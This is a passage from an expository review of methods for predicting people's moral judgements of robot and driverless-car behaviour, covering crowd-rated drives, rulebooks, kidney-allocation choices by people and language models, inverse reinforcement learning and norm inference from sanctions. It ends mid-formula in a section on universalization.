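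The reply gives a good reason to ask people how they want risks divided, but a weaker reason to use the Moral Machine's answers. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may have no settled view about whether a car should move 20 centimetres to the left, so researchers who want to predict judgements of ordinary driving need to ask about it directly.

### The Reasonable Crowd

For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the driverless-car company Motional, built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator. They sent a car through each one in several ways, producing 576 drives. Sixty-five annotators on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the one that showed more reasonable driving. The annotators gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Each had to have driven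 more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test of easy pairs.

The researchers measured how far annotators agreed about a pair as

*a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)*

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers who preferred each drive. In one pair, 10 annotators picked one drive and 4 picked the other, so *a* is 6/14, or 0.43. A unanimous vote gives 1 and a tie gives 0. Agreement was above 0.8 for 763 of the pairs (45 percent), which means that more than nine in ten annotators chose the same drive. It was 0.2 or lower, a split of 60 to 40 or closer, for 180 pairs (11 percent).

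### How a rulebook ranks two drives

The researchers wanted to know whether rules written by experts could reproduce these choices. They calculated how badly each drive broke each of 14 rules. For example, a car scores zero on the speed limit rule if it stays within the limit, and scores more the faster it goes above the limit and the longer it stays there. Experts who had not seen the annotators' choices then arranged the rules into a rulebook.

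Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the drivable surface. The next group was keeping clear of pedestrians, slowing down visibly for anyone in the car's path, yielding to other vehicles and driving on the correct side of the road. Keeping a distance from other vehicles ranked lower, and obeying the speed limit and staying in lane were near the bottom.

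To compare two drives, a computer applies the rulebook as follows:

1. It finds the highest-priority rule that each drive breaks.
2. If those rules differ in priority, the drive that breaks the lower-priority rule wins.
3. If both drives break the same rule, the one that breaks it less badly wins.
4. If the experts set no order between the two rules, or neither drive breaks any rule, the rulebook gives no answer.

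Suppose the car hits another car in one drive and a pedestrian in the other. The first drive ranks higher, however severe the crash and whatever else the car did. In a real pair of this kind, 29 of 34 annotators agreed with this ranking. The other five may have misread the video, because the simulator did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

A strict order does worse when one option slightly breaks an important rule and the other badly breaks a lesser one. In another pair, one drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Staying on the correct side has higher priority, so the rulebook ranks the first drive higher, but all 14 annotators chose the second. They were evidently weighing how bad each breach was. A strict rulebook can't account for this, though the Bradley-Terry formula with features can.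 Helou and colleagues suggest that a less strict rulebook could ignore small enough breaches of high-priority rules, with a threshold learned from data.

### How well the rulebook did

The rulebook matched the crowd's choice on 78.9 percent of the pairs it could rank. The researchers determined the crowd's choice from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all the votes. The median annotator agreed with those scores on 84.1 percent of the pairs they had judged, so the rulebook seems to come within about five percentage points of a typical person.

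The real gap is larger, because the rulebook gave no answer for 118 of the 1,682 pairs. The rulebook's score falls to about 73 percent if those pairs count as failures, or to about 77 percent if a coin toss decides them. The annotators had a small advantage, because their own votes helped set the scores. When the researchers compared the rulebook with individual annotators, about three quarters of the annotators matched the crowd's choices more often than the rulebook did, even after a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests learned from the data) filled in the missing answers.

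The table below compares this combination with three models that learned only from the annotators' choices. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of rule breaches, much like the Bradley-Terry formula with features, and a random forest combines many decision trees. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which a method matched the crowd.

| Method | All pairs | Near-even pairs (*a* up to 0.2) | Near-unanimous pairs (*a* above 0.8) |
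|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| Decision tree | 76.4 | 56.5 | 86.4 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Random forest | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |

Errors on near-even pairs do little harm, since almost half the annotators would have made the same choice. The near-unanimous pairs are a better test. In about 13 percent of these (about 100 pairs), the rulebook combination favoured the drive that at least nine in ten people thought less reasonable, roughly twice the random forest's error rate.

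However, accuracy counts every error equally. In the pair with the two collisions, the random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better than hitting the car. A rulebook with pedestrian safety at the top can't make that mistake if its inputs are right, and an engineer can trace any ranking to the rule that decided it. A company might reasonably accept a few more errors about road etiquette for these advantages.

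The disagreements also helped the researchers find faults in the rules. In one pair, a car changed lanes to keep the distance the rulebook required from pedestrians who were not on the road. All 14 annotators preferred the drive without the lane change, which suggested that the required distance was too large. Other pairs showed that the rulebook needed rules about comfort and about giving way at crosswalks.

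The study covers only a small part of driving. The simulated world had two maps, constant sunshine, and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. Annotators couldn't easily judge speed or comfort from a video. All of them had to be experienced drivers, so the data also provide little evidence about people who only encounter driverless cars on foot or in a wheelchair.

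Asking which drive is "more reasonable" also limits how well the data can predict moral judgements, because the answer can depend on smoothness, efficiency and caution as well as right and wrong. An annotator might consider a hesitant drive unreasonable without thinking anyone had done wrong, or prefer the better of two drives while condemning both. The data are therefore good evidence of what people think of driving, but only indirect evidence of what they would blame a car for.

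### One order of priority or many?

One possible reason for the rulebook's errors is that people's priorities change with the situation. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the Reasonable Crowd data. They wrote 19 rules, sorted them into groups, and ranked the groups instead of the individual rules, because 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Their comparison used five groups, with rules that directly affect safety ranked highest.

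When the researchers ranked the groups of rules in the same order for every scenario, their rulebook matched the crowd on 80.9 percent of pairs, slightly more than the earlier rulebook did. Tuning the thresholds in the rules, such as how close is too close, raised this to 81.8 percent. The researchers then kept safety at the top and had a computer choose the best order of the other four groups separately for each scenario. Agreement rose to 86.0 percent, or to 85.1 percent when the computer could swap only neighbouring groups.

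Chang and colleagues conclude that people's priorities depend on context. This is plausible, but the 86 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The average scenario has about 18 pairs, and four groups can be ranked in 24 ways. Choosing whichever ranking best fits the known answers will nearly always improve the fit, even if context makes no difference. The researchers avoided this problem with the tuned thresholds by testing them on held-back data, but they report no such test for the priorities. The result therefore shows that flexible priorities fit people's past choices better, but not that they would predict new ones. Researchers could test this by choosing each scenario's ranking from half of its pairs and checking it against the rest.

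One of their examples is better evidence that context matters. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the fixed order favours a sudden lane change to get away from them, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest this was because the pedestrians, not the car, had caused the lack of space. If that is right, a better rulebook would separate breaches the car causes from breaches others cause. This distinction would be easier to apply to new situations than a different order for each.

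Small changes in how a rule defines its terms can also affect the results. When the researchers changed how the software decides which vehicles count as in front or to the side, the favoured drive changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. An engineer who relies on a rulebook's explanations should therefore check them separately from its choices.

### People who change their answers

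The annotators in the Reasonable Crowd had to pick one of the two videos, and the data do not show whether they would have picked the same one a week later. Researchers studying kidney allocation have examined both issues. Boerstler and colleagues showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice.

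In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On three easy pairs of patients, more than 99 percent of answers favoured the same patient, and participants almost never changed their minds. On three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. The sample was small and American, and none of the participants had a stake in the outcome, so doctors or patients might be more or less consistent.

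These repeated answers help resolve the ambiguity in a Bradley-Terry probability. On one controversial pair, 53 percent of all answers favoured patient A and 47 percent favoured patient B. If participants who saw the pair 20 times had chosen at random, they would have given their more frequent answer about 59 percent of the time, but they gave it 86 percent of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people with fairly steady views who disagreed with one another.

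Carelessness does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair, for example. They were also less consistent when the weights fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they wavered when the choice was close. This second finding may partly result from how the weights were fitted, because a fifth of the answers used came from the repeated pairs.

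If close calls do cause the changes, a single answer is least reliable on close pairs, which also show designers much more than easy ones do about how a person trades one feature against another. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high.

They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers trained each single-session model on about 60 answers but used all of a person's sessions to compare different people, and a model with less data makes noisier predictions. Even for a simulated participant who followed one fixed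 rule, single-session models agreed only 89 percent of the time. People's own inconsistency therefore accounts for about nine of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between their sessions.

*Moral Change or Noise?*, a later study, used the same kind of question with many more people. Of its participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The researchers repeated six pairs twice within each session as well as across sessions, which can help separate two kinds of change. Someone who gives different answers within a few minutes is probably unsure or inattentive, while someone who is consistent within each session but switches between sessions may have changed their mind. A judgement predictor should treat the first kind as uncertainty, but the second means its training data are out of date.

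### Models that rarely hesitate

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave similar questions to language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, and compared the results with people's answers from earlier studies. When one patient was better on every count, the models' answers nearly always matched people's. The answers diverged when each patient was better on some counts.

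In one experiment, people and language models chose between two patients, who could be young or old, drink rarely or often, and be healthy or have skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally favoured the young, but they made trade-offs and would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and was in poor health. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other features, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Each of these models ranked patients by one feature above all others, much as a strict rulebook ranks drives.

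The models also answered more uniformly than people. Across 14 pairs, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, 0.2 to 6 percent of its answers did, depending on the model. In another experiment, participants could flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option fairly often and the models almost never did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference overall.

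Dickerson and colleagues argue that the variety of a model's answers matters because a company would deploy one model to answer many people's questions. They therefore defend comparing one model with a crowd, even though a single person would not be expected to show a crowd's variety. Their argument works for a model that gives recommendations, but a judgement predictor has to forecast how people's answers divide, and these experiments did not ask the models for a forecast. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

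Further training on people's choices improved the models' predictions. The researchers took 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, trained four small models on 30 of each person's answers, and tested the models on the other ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77 percent of choices correctly, up from 58 percent before this training. An ordinary decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78 percent, so the language model's general knowledge gave it no advantage on this task.

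When the data included coin flips, the trained models began to use that option, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Part of this failure was probably unavoidable. The models were given descriptions of the two patients but no information about the person choosing. If one person hesitates over a pair that another finds easy, no model could predict both responses correctly from the descriptions alone.

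### What a forced choice hides

When people must choose between A and B, their recorded vote is the same whether they are sure of the answer, can barely tell the options apart, or are appalled by both. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked people to explain their decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Some changed their opinions as they reasoned, or wanted more information before they would judge. A dataset of forced choices would record only the patient they finally chose.

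Designers can add a third answer, "no preference", and extend the Bradley-Terry model to predict it. One common version gives the third answer a weight that depends on both scores:

*P(no preference) = ν·exp((s₁ + s₂)/2) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + ν·exp((s₁ + s₂)/2)]*

The number *ν*, also learned from the votes, reflects how readily people decline to choose. If *ν* is 1 and the two options have equal scores, the model predicts that a third of people will have no preference. For reversing and creeping forward, with scores of 2.2 and 0, it predicts that 69 percent will prefer reversing, 8 percent will prefer creeping forward, and 23 percent will have no preference.

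This formula assumes that people decline to choose because the options are close, but they may have other reasons. Interviewed by Fetzer (2026) in *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may flip the coin because they do not want to be responsible for the outcome. Others may think neither option is acceptable. If a robot's designers recorded both groups' answers as "no preference", they would conclude that the robot could take either option.

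It is therefore more useful to let people say why they are not choosing. "These are equally good" means the robot can take the quicker option. "Both are wrong" means it should look for another option. If half of the people who preferred waiting to creeping would also have called waiting wrong, the designers need to know that before they program the robot to wait. "I need to know more" usually means the description left out something people consider important, such as whether the wheelchair user has room to turn round.

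## Learning from what people do

Collecting votes and ratings requires somebody to recruit participants and write questions, whereas a delivery robot's cameras record people stepping aside, overtaking and squeezing past all day. The recordings capture behaviour with real stakes, including in situations that no researcher thought to ask about. But they only show what people did, and a judgement predictor has to forecast what people think of an act.

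### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine learns the behaviour that scores best. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. An early treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Since people make mistakes, later versions usually assume only that people choose better acts more often:

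*P(a | s) = exp(b·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(b·Q(s, a′))*

Here *Q(s, a)* is the value to the person of doing *a* in situation *s*, counting later consequences, and the sum runs over every available act. *b* measures how reliably the person picks the better act. If *b* is 0, all acts are equally likely, and if it is very large, the person nearly always picks the best one. With two acts, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to conduct instead of votes. The learner looks for the values that make the observed acts most probable.

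Suppose a driver yields to people waiting at a crossing 60 percent of the time. Then *b* times the difference in value between yielding and driving on must be the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The record determines only that product, so a driver who cares a lot about pedestrians but chooses erratically can leave the same record as one who cares slightly and chooses carefully.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model of this type to recordings of highway traffic. It works as follows:

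1. The software generates a limited set of paths the driver could have taken, such as staying in lane or changing lanes at various speeds.
2. It predicts how nearby vehicles would respond to each path and calculates the path's features, including how much it would make other drivers brake.
3. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get the path's reward, and converts the rewards into probabilities with the exponential formula.
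4. It compares the features of the path the driver really took with the average the model expected, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference.

If drivers make others brake less than the model expects, for example, the penalty for causing braking goes up. Models fitted to individual drivers matched their driving better than one model for everybody. Predicting the other vehicles' reactions was also critical. The same general approach works for choosing routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used it in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving.

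A model like Huang's can show that drivers avoid making others brake, but not whether they think making others brake is rude or just don't want to be hit from behind. This may not matter for a machine that only has to drive well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward function. A judgement predictor does need people's reasons, because those reasons affect how they judge the same act when someone else does it. A driver who keeps her distance to protect her own paintwork may not care if a robot squeezes past someone else's car.

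### Norms as a shared cause

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people explain behaviour by both individual desires and a norm that applies to everyone present. If a stranger in a cafeteria carries a tray to a rack at the far end of the room, most people would suspect a rule, but a learner that explains all behaviour by individual rewards would conclude that the stranger likes returning trays. Because the norm is shared, each new person's behaviour is further evidence about it, whereas desires have to be inferred separately for each person.

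They tested this on 200 Americans recruited online, using two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey has not noticed, then either asks Bailey to return the tray or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Some participants rated how likely the norm was, how likely the characters were to want certain things, and how they would act in each case. Tan and Ong used these ratings to set the probabilities in a model that updates its belief in a norm *N* by Bayes' rule:

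*P(N | act) ∝ P(act | N) × P(N)*

The model then predicted how other participants would rate the norm and the characters' desires after learning what the characters did. Seeing Bailey leave the tray made people less confident that a norm existed, and imagining Casey's request restored some of that confidence. The littering story produced the same pattern. Predictions from three versions of the model, which combined norms and desires differently, correlated with people's ratings at between 0.83 and 0.98.

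Those correlations are less impressive than they look. In the tray story, a version of the model that left norms out correlated at 0.944, the same as the most complete model. The littering results are stronger evidence for including norms, since leaving them out cut the correlation from 0.93 to 0.77. Many participants were also certain of both norms before anyone in the stories acted. The experiment was therefore better suited to showing people losing confidence in a familiar norm than discovering a new one, which a robot in an unfamiliar city would need to do.

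### A learner among apple farmers

Tan later helped turn the idea into software. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulated agents gathering apples beside a river, where the apples grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five rules. Some were prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others were obligations with a trigger and a deadline. For example, when the river was more than 30 percent dirty, an agent in the cleaner's role had 20 time steps to clean it.

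A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible rules. For each rule, it used the exponential formula again to calculate how likely the others' actions would be if they were pursuing their own rewards under that rule, then updated its confidence in that rule. After 300 steps, it had adopted 83 percent of the real rules, meaning it was at least 95 percent confident in each. Agents that learn norms by trial and error may need millions of steps.

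But only 32 percent of the rules it adopted were real. Watching for longer lowered this figure, which had been 47 percent a quarter of the way through. Some of the false rules were near-duplicates of real ones with a different threshold. Others came from accidental patterns in what people did. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. Nobody had ever moved in those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

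The newcomer also missed a real rule, which obliged farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaner around, and after 300 steps the newcomer gave the rule a probability of only about 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner should distinguish a rule that people can't easily keep from one that doesn't exist.

In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. One reason is that only agents in the right role could demonstrate an obligation, and only when something triggered it. Similarly, a robot might watch hundreds of pedestrians without seeing any of them need to give way to a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement.

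When the researchers started with only novices, the agents still converged on shared rules, many of them pointless. The same could happen with delivery robots that learn pavement norms partly from other delivery robots, which is a risk for anyone planning to train them this way.

### What a honk adds

Nobody in the apple world punished anybody. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions give agents a motive to comply and also provide evidence that a norm exists. A small example shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose a car is trying to learn whether drivers in a town have a norm of yielding at a certain type of crossing. It assumes the following probabilities:

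| Observation | Chance if the norm exists | Chance if it doesn't | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver yields | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| A driver fails to yield | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| A failure draws a honk | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10.00 |
| A failure draws no honk | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The car starts with even odds and watches ten drivers, of whom five yield. The odds in favour of the norm become

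*(0.60/0.30)⁵ × (0.40/0.70)⁵ ≈ 1.95*

or 1.95 to 1, which is barely evidence at all. Now suppose another driver honks at one of the five who failed to yield, and nobody honks at the other four. The odds become

*1.95 × (0.20/0.02) × (0.80/0.98)⁴ ≈ 8.7*

If drivers yielded at the same rate, the car would have to watch more than 30 of them to learn as much from their conduct alone. The car can learn more from reactions than from conduct because failures to yield are common whether or not anyone objects, while honks are rare unless someone does.

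The result depends heavily on what else makes people honk. If, without the norm, warnings and bad tempers made the chance of a honk 0.10 instead of 0.02, the odds would be only 2.4 to 1. Silence is also evidence, so if nobody had honked at any of the five, the odds would have fallen to about 0.7 to 1, slightly against the norm.

Software can also learn directly from sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), simulated agents could "zap" one another. Each agent had a classifier that learned from everybody's zaps to predict what the group would punish, and got a small bonus for punishing in line with its classifier. The paper compares this to cars sharing a database of honks, which would let them adapt to each city's driving customs. In two games that required cooperation, groups with the classifier earned more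 on average than groups without it. In a separate test using one of these games, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did less well.

Some groups nevertheless settled on planting blue berries, although every agent preferred red or green. Their classifiers had correctly learned what the group punished, and that punishment kept the agents planting blue. Agents also zapped rivals to get to the berries first, just as an impatient driver may honk at someone who is doing nothing wrong.

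The system also treated every unused opportunity to punish as approval, so it would have misread the Roberts family's silent sidestep. The calculation above handles silence better because it accounts for the 80 percent of failures that draw no honk even where the norm exists.

Sanctions also depend on who can impose them. Pedestrians and wheelchair users have no horn, so a database of honks mostly records drivers' opinions. People may also punish some groups more readily than others for the same act. If drivers honk at cyclists for a manoeuvre they tolerate from cars, a classifier will learn that cyclists offend more. That might predict honking accurately, but a designer who treats it as a prediction of moral judgement is defining wrongdoing by the drivers' prejudice or power. Comparing how people react when different people perform the same act would at least reveal the problem.

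### One record, many explanations

What people do raises a similar problem, because they often break norms they endorse. A driver may speed out of habit while thinking that speeding is wrong, or slow down only because of a camera. Pedestrians may let a car go first because they are afraid of it. A learner that treated Ackerman's climb over the kerb as a preference would infer the opposite of what Ackerman wanted.

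An act that people avoid completely leaves almost no data. Drivers hardly ever take a short cut along the pavement, so a learner can infer that the act has low value to them, but not whether they avoid it because it is wrong or because it would damage the car. A successful norm can also remove the examples needed to learn it. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose and then collapsed. They could not establish why, but one possible explanation is that the agents had stopped doing what the group punished, so the classifiers received no more examples and forgot the rule, and the behaviour returned.

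Even a single well-recorded decision allows a wide range of motives. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, give the example of a driver who wants to turn right as another car approaches and speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the driver waits, and the weights *w* on safety and 1 − *w* on progress describe her values, then

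*0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w)*

which means that *w* is at least 0.39. She might care about nothing except safety, or care more about progress than about safety. This range also assumes that she weighs the two against each other and correctly anticipates the other car. She may instead reject anything below a minimum level of safety and only then think about progress, or she may plan for the worst case without predicting what the other driver will do. Each assumption gives a different reading of the same wait.

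More data would narrow the range if the researcher knew how the driver reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such knowledge no amount of data is enough. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into conduct and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if

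*p(R) = π*

where *π* is everything the person would do in every situation. For any conduct and any reward function whatever, some planner makes the equation true. Consider a driver who never yields. She may want to save time and plan well. She may want to protect pedestrians and get every decision backwards. Or she may have no preferences at all and a planner that produces this conduct regardless. All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour everywhere, so watching her for longer can't separate them.

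Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, doesn't help to identify what a person wants. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the explanation. "She wants to do exactly what she does" takes hardly more code than a description of her conduct. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to specify when she is forgetful, hurried or overconfident. Any account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the rewards and the planner are both reversed. Their proof assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, and they give qualitative arguments for their conjecture that realistic accounts are longer.

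No one seriously believes that bad drivers care about pedestrians but consistently act against that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observations can't rule this out, so people reject it using assumptions they already share about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions. An engineer who uses the exponential formula makes one such assumption, that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. It fails when errors are systematic. For example, a system that learns this way would infer that someone who always underestimates journey times enjoys being late.

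The proof is a bigger obstacle to discovering what people really want than to predicting their verdicts. A survey can check whether people call an act wrong without separating their values from their biases. The difficulty returns when a designer has no verdicts and tries to infer them from what people do. The designer must assume something about how judgement leads to action, and cannot derive that assumption from the recordings.

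### What people approve of and what they choose

Experiments confirm that people's choices can differ from their moral judgements. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked online participants in six studies about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that always protected their passengers. If sales followed these preferences, a company that inferred moral judgements from them would wrongly conclude that the public favours protecting passengers. The studies recorded what participants said about buying, not actual purchases, so they show a gap between judgement and intention, and real buyers might behave differently.

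Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, went further and staged a dilemma. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse. They did not know the shock was fake. People who faced the choice only hypothetically were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it for real. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas also did not predict what they did with the mice, though those answers did predict some of what people felt and thought while deciding. Designers who want to know how pedestrians will act therefore shouldn't rely on what pedestrians say about imaginary cases, and inferring people's opinions from their actions looks no safer.

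*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) suggests that language models can keep moral opinions separate from accounts of how people behave, even though they learn from text that contains both. The cases involve somebody who witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary. The crimes vary across four levels of severity, and the culprits range from strangers to close relatives. Six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

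On average, the models rated reporting as right in more than 90 percent of cases but predicted that people would do it in only about half. The predicted rate of reporting fell sharply as the witness's relationship to the culprit became closer, and the models' explanations used more words about loyalty. When asked for their own decision, the models chose to report more than 90 percent of the time, in line with their judgements of what is right rather than their predictions about people.

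The results for four versions of OLMo, an openly available model, were less clear-cut. One predicted that people would report crimes 75 percent of the time but judged reporting right only 58 percent of the time. The decisions of all four were still closer to their moral judgements than to their predictions about people. The study's "decisions" are also only answers to a question, and a software agent with access to an email account might act differently.

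The study had no data on what human witnesses would do, so the accuracy of its predictions is unknown. Four annotators judged whether someone *should* report the crime in 80 of the cases, but their judgements can't validate predictions about whether people *would* report it. The reported average error against these judgements is also inconsistent, at 0.227 in the main text and 0.254 in the appendix.

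A judgement predictor has to answer whether people would *think* it right to report, and none of the three questions covers that. A robot's designers could easily ask a model "Do people do this?" and treat the answer as a prediction of moral judgement. In these dilemmas, they would then conclude that people see nothing wrong with covering up for a brother. The models' own verdicts are not predictions of human verdicts either.

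### Getting more out of conduct

Modelling people's mistakes explicitly can improve inferences from their conduct. In the crossing example, drivers yielded 60 percent of the time under the norm and 30 percent without it. Suppose a quarter of drivers never notice the pedestrian, whether or not there is a norm. Then 80 percent of those who do notice yield under the norm (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), compared with 40 percent without it.

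If the car can detect which drivers noticed the pedestrian, perhaps because they slowed down or turned to look, the odds from the same five yields in ten depend on what the other five drivers saw. If none of those five saw the pedestrian, their driving on is not evidence about the norm, and the five yields make the odds 32 to 1 in favour. If all five saw the pedestrian, the odds are 7.6 to 1 against. The original odds of 1.95 to 1 were so weak because they mixed the two situations.

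This remedy requires a correct theory of the mistakes people make. If the software assumes that drivers who ignore pedestrians must have been distracted, it will infer a norm of courtesy even in a town where drivers have no such norm. Armstrong and Mindermann mention researchers who model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with a person's preferences. That helps with the biases they include, but people have many others.

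A designer can also combine conduct with stated judgements, since both can be evidence of the same opinion. Suppose a company shows witnesses recordings of drivers who failed to yield, and finds that 20 percent of those who condemned a failure had honked at it, compared with 2 percent of those who didn't condemn it. If 11 percent of witnesses honk at such failures at another crossing, about half of the witnesses there probably disapprove, since half of 20 percent plus half of 2 percent is 11 percent. The company can therefore use the survey to estimate disapproval from honking at crossings where it has surveyed nobody.

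The conversion works only if people at both crossings honk for the same reasons. It would overstate disapproval in a city where drivers honk constantly, and it is useless for witnesses on foot. The company would need separate figures for shouts, complaints and detours, preferably for each group of people. It should also predict verdicts and conduct separately.

Asking people directly is most useful when their behaviour doesn't make their moral judgements clear. At 1.95 to 1, a few dozen interviews with local drivers and pedestrians could be more informative than weeks of recordings. Interviews are also the only practical source of judgements about acts that nobody performs. For example, people can say what they think of a robot driving through a playground before any robot has done it.

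But a robot that stops passers-by to ask what they thought of it is itself a nuisance, and the people willing to answer may be unusually patient or annoyed. It would be less intrusive for the operator to show recordings of the encounter to a sample of local people later, after removing anything that identifies those involved. If the encounter happened on a narrow pavement, the sample should include wheelchair users. They have few ways to get round a robot, so their behaviour is often the least informative about what they think of it.

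## Modelling the reasoning behind a judgement

A model trained on people's verdicts, choices or conduct is most reliable in cases that resemble its training data, but a robot will keep meeting cases that don't. An alternative is to model the steps people take to reach a verdict, then apply those steps to the new case. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, using exceptions to rules as their example. A machine that follows written rules makes mistakes when a rule is too general for an unusual case. Learning from examples doesn't solve this if the exception looks nothing like the examples. People often recognise a good exception the first time they meet it, so they are presumably doing more than matching it to past cases.

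Suppose five people are queuing to order sandwiches at a deli with one cashier, and a delivery robot arrives to collect a lunch that isn't on the shelf. It could go to the front and take 15 seconds to ask whether the order will be ready soon. A judgement predictor has to estimate how many people would think that wrong.

### Three ways to judge a queue-jumper

The quickest way to judge whether someone may skip a queue is to apply a rule. Under "wait your turn", the robot is wrong to go to the front, but so is a customer who has dropped his spoon and wants another. A looser rule, that people may go to the front if they aren't buying anything, allows the robot's question, but it also allows somebody to hold up the queue with a long list of questions about next week's catering.

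People can also weigh outcomes. If five customers are ahead of the robot and each takes a minute, the robot would have to wait five minutes. Asking at once would delay each customer by 15 seconds, or 75 seconds in total, so it saves time overall. A man who goes to the front to order a sandwich saves himself five minutes and delays five people by a minute each. This leaves the total waiting time unchanged, but few people in the queue would be indifferent to it.

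The objection to someone skipping a sandwich queue makes more sense if people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which psychologists call universalization. If everyone who wanted a sandwich felt free to go to the front, there would be no queue. The question is what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, not if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but dentistry isn't wrong, because most people who are free to become dentists don't want to.

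For the robot, the answer depends on how many others would like to ask. If it is the only courier with a question all lunchtime, letting every courier ask does no harm. If 20 couriers would like to ask and all of them did, the cashier would spend the lunch hour answering them. Under universalization, even the first question is then wrong, whether or not the other 19 couriers would actually ask.

### The lake and the fishing hook

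Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this idea into a formula for the chance that somebody finds an act acceptable:

*P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β))*

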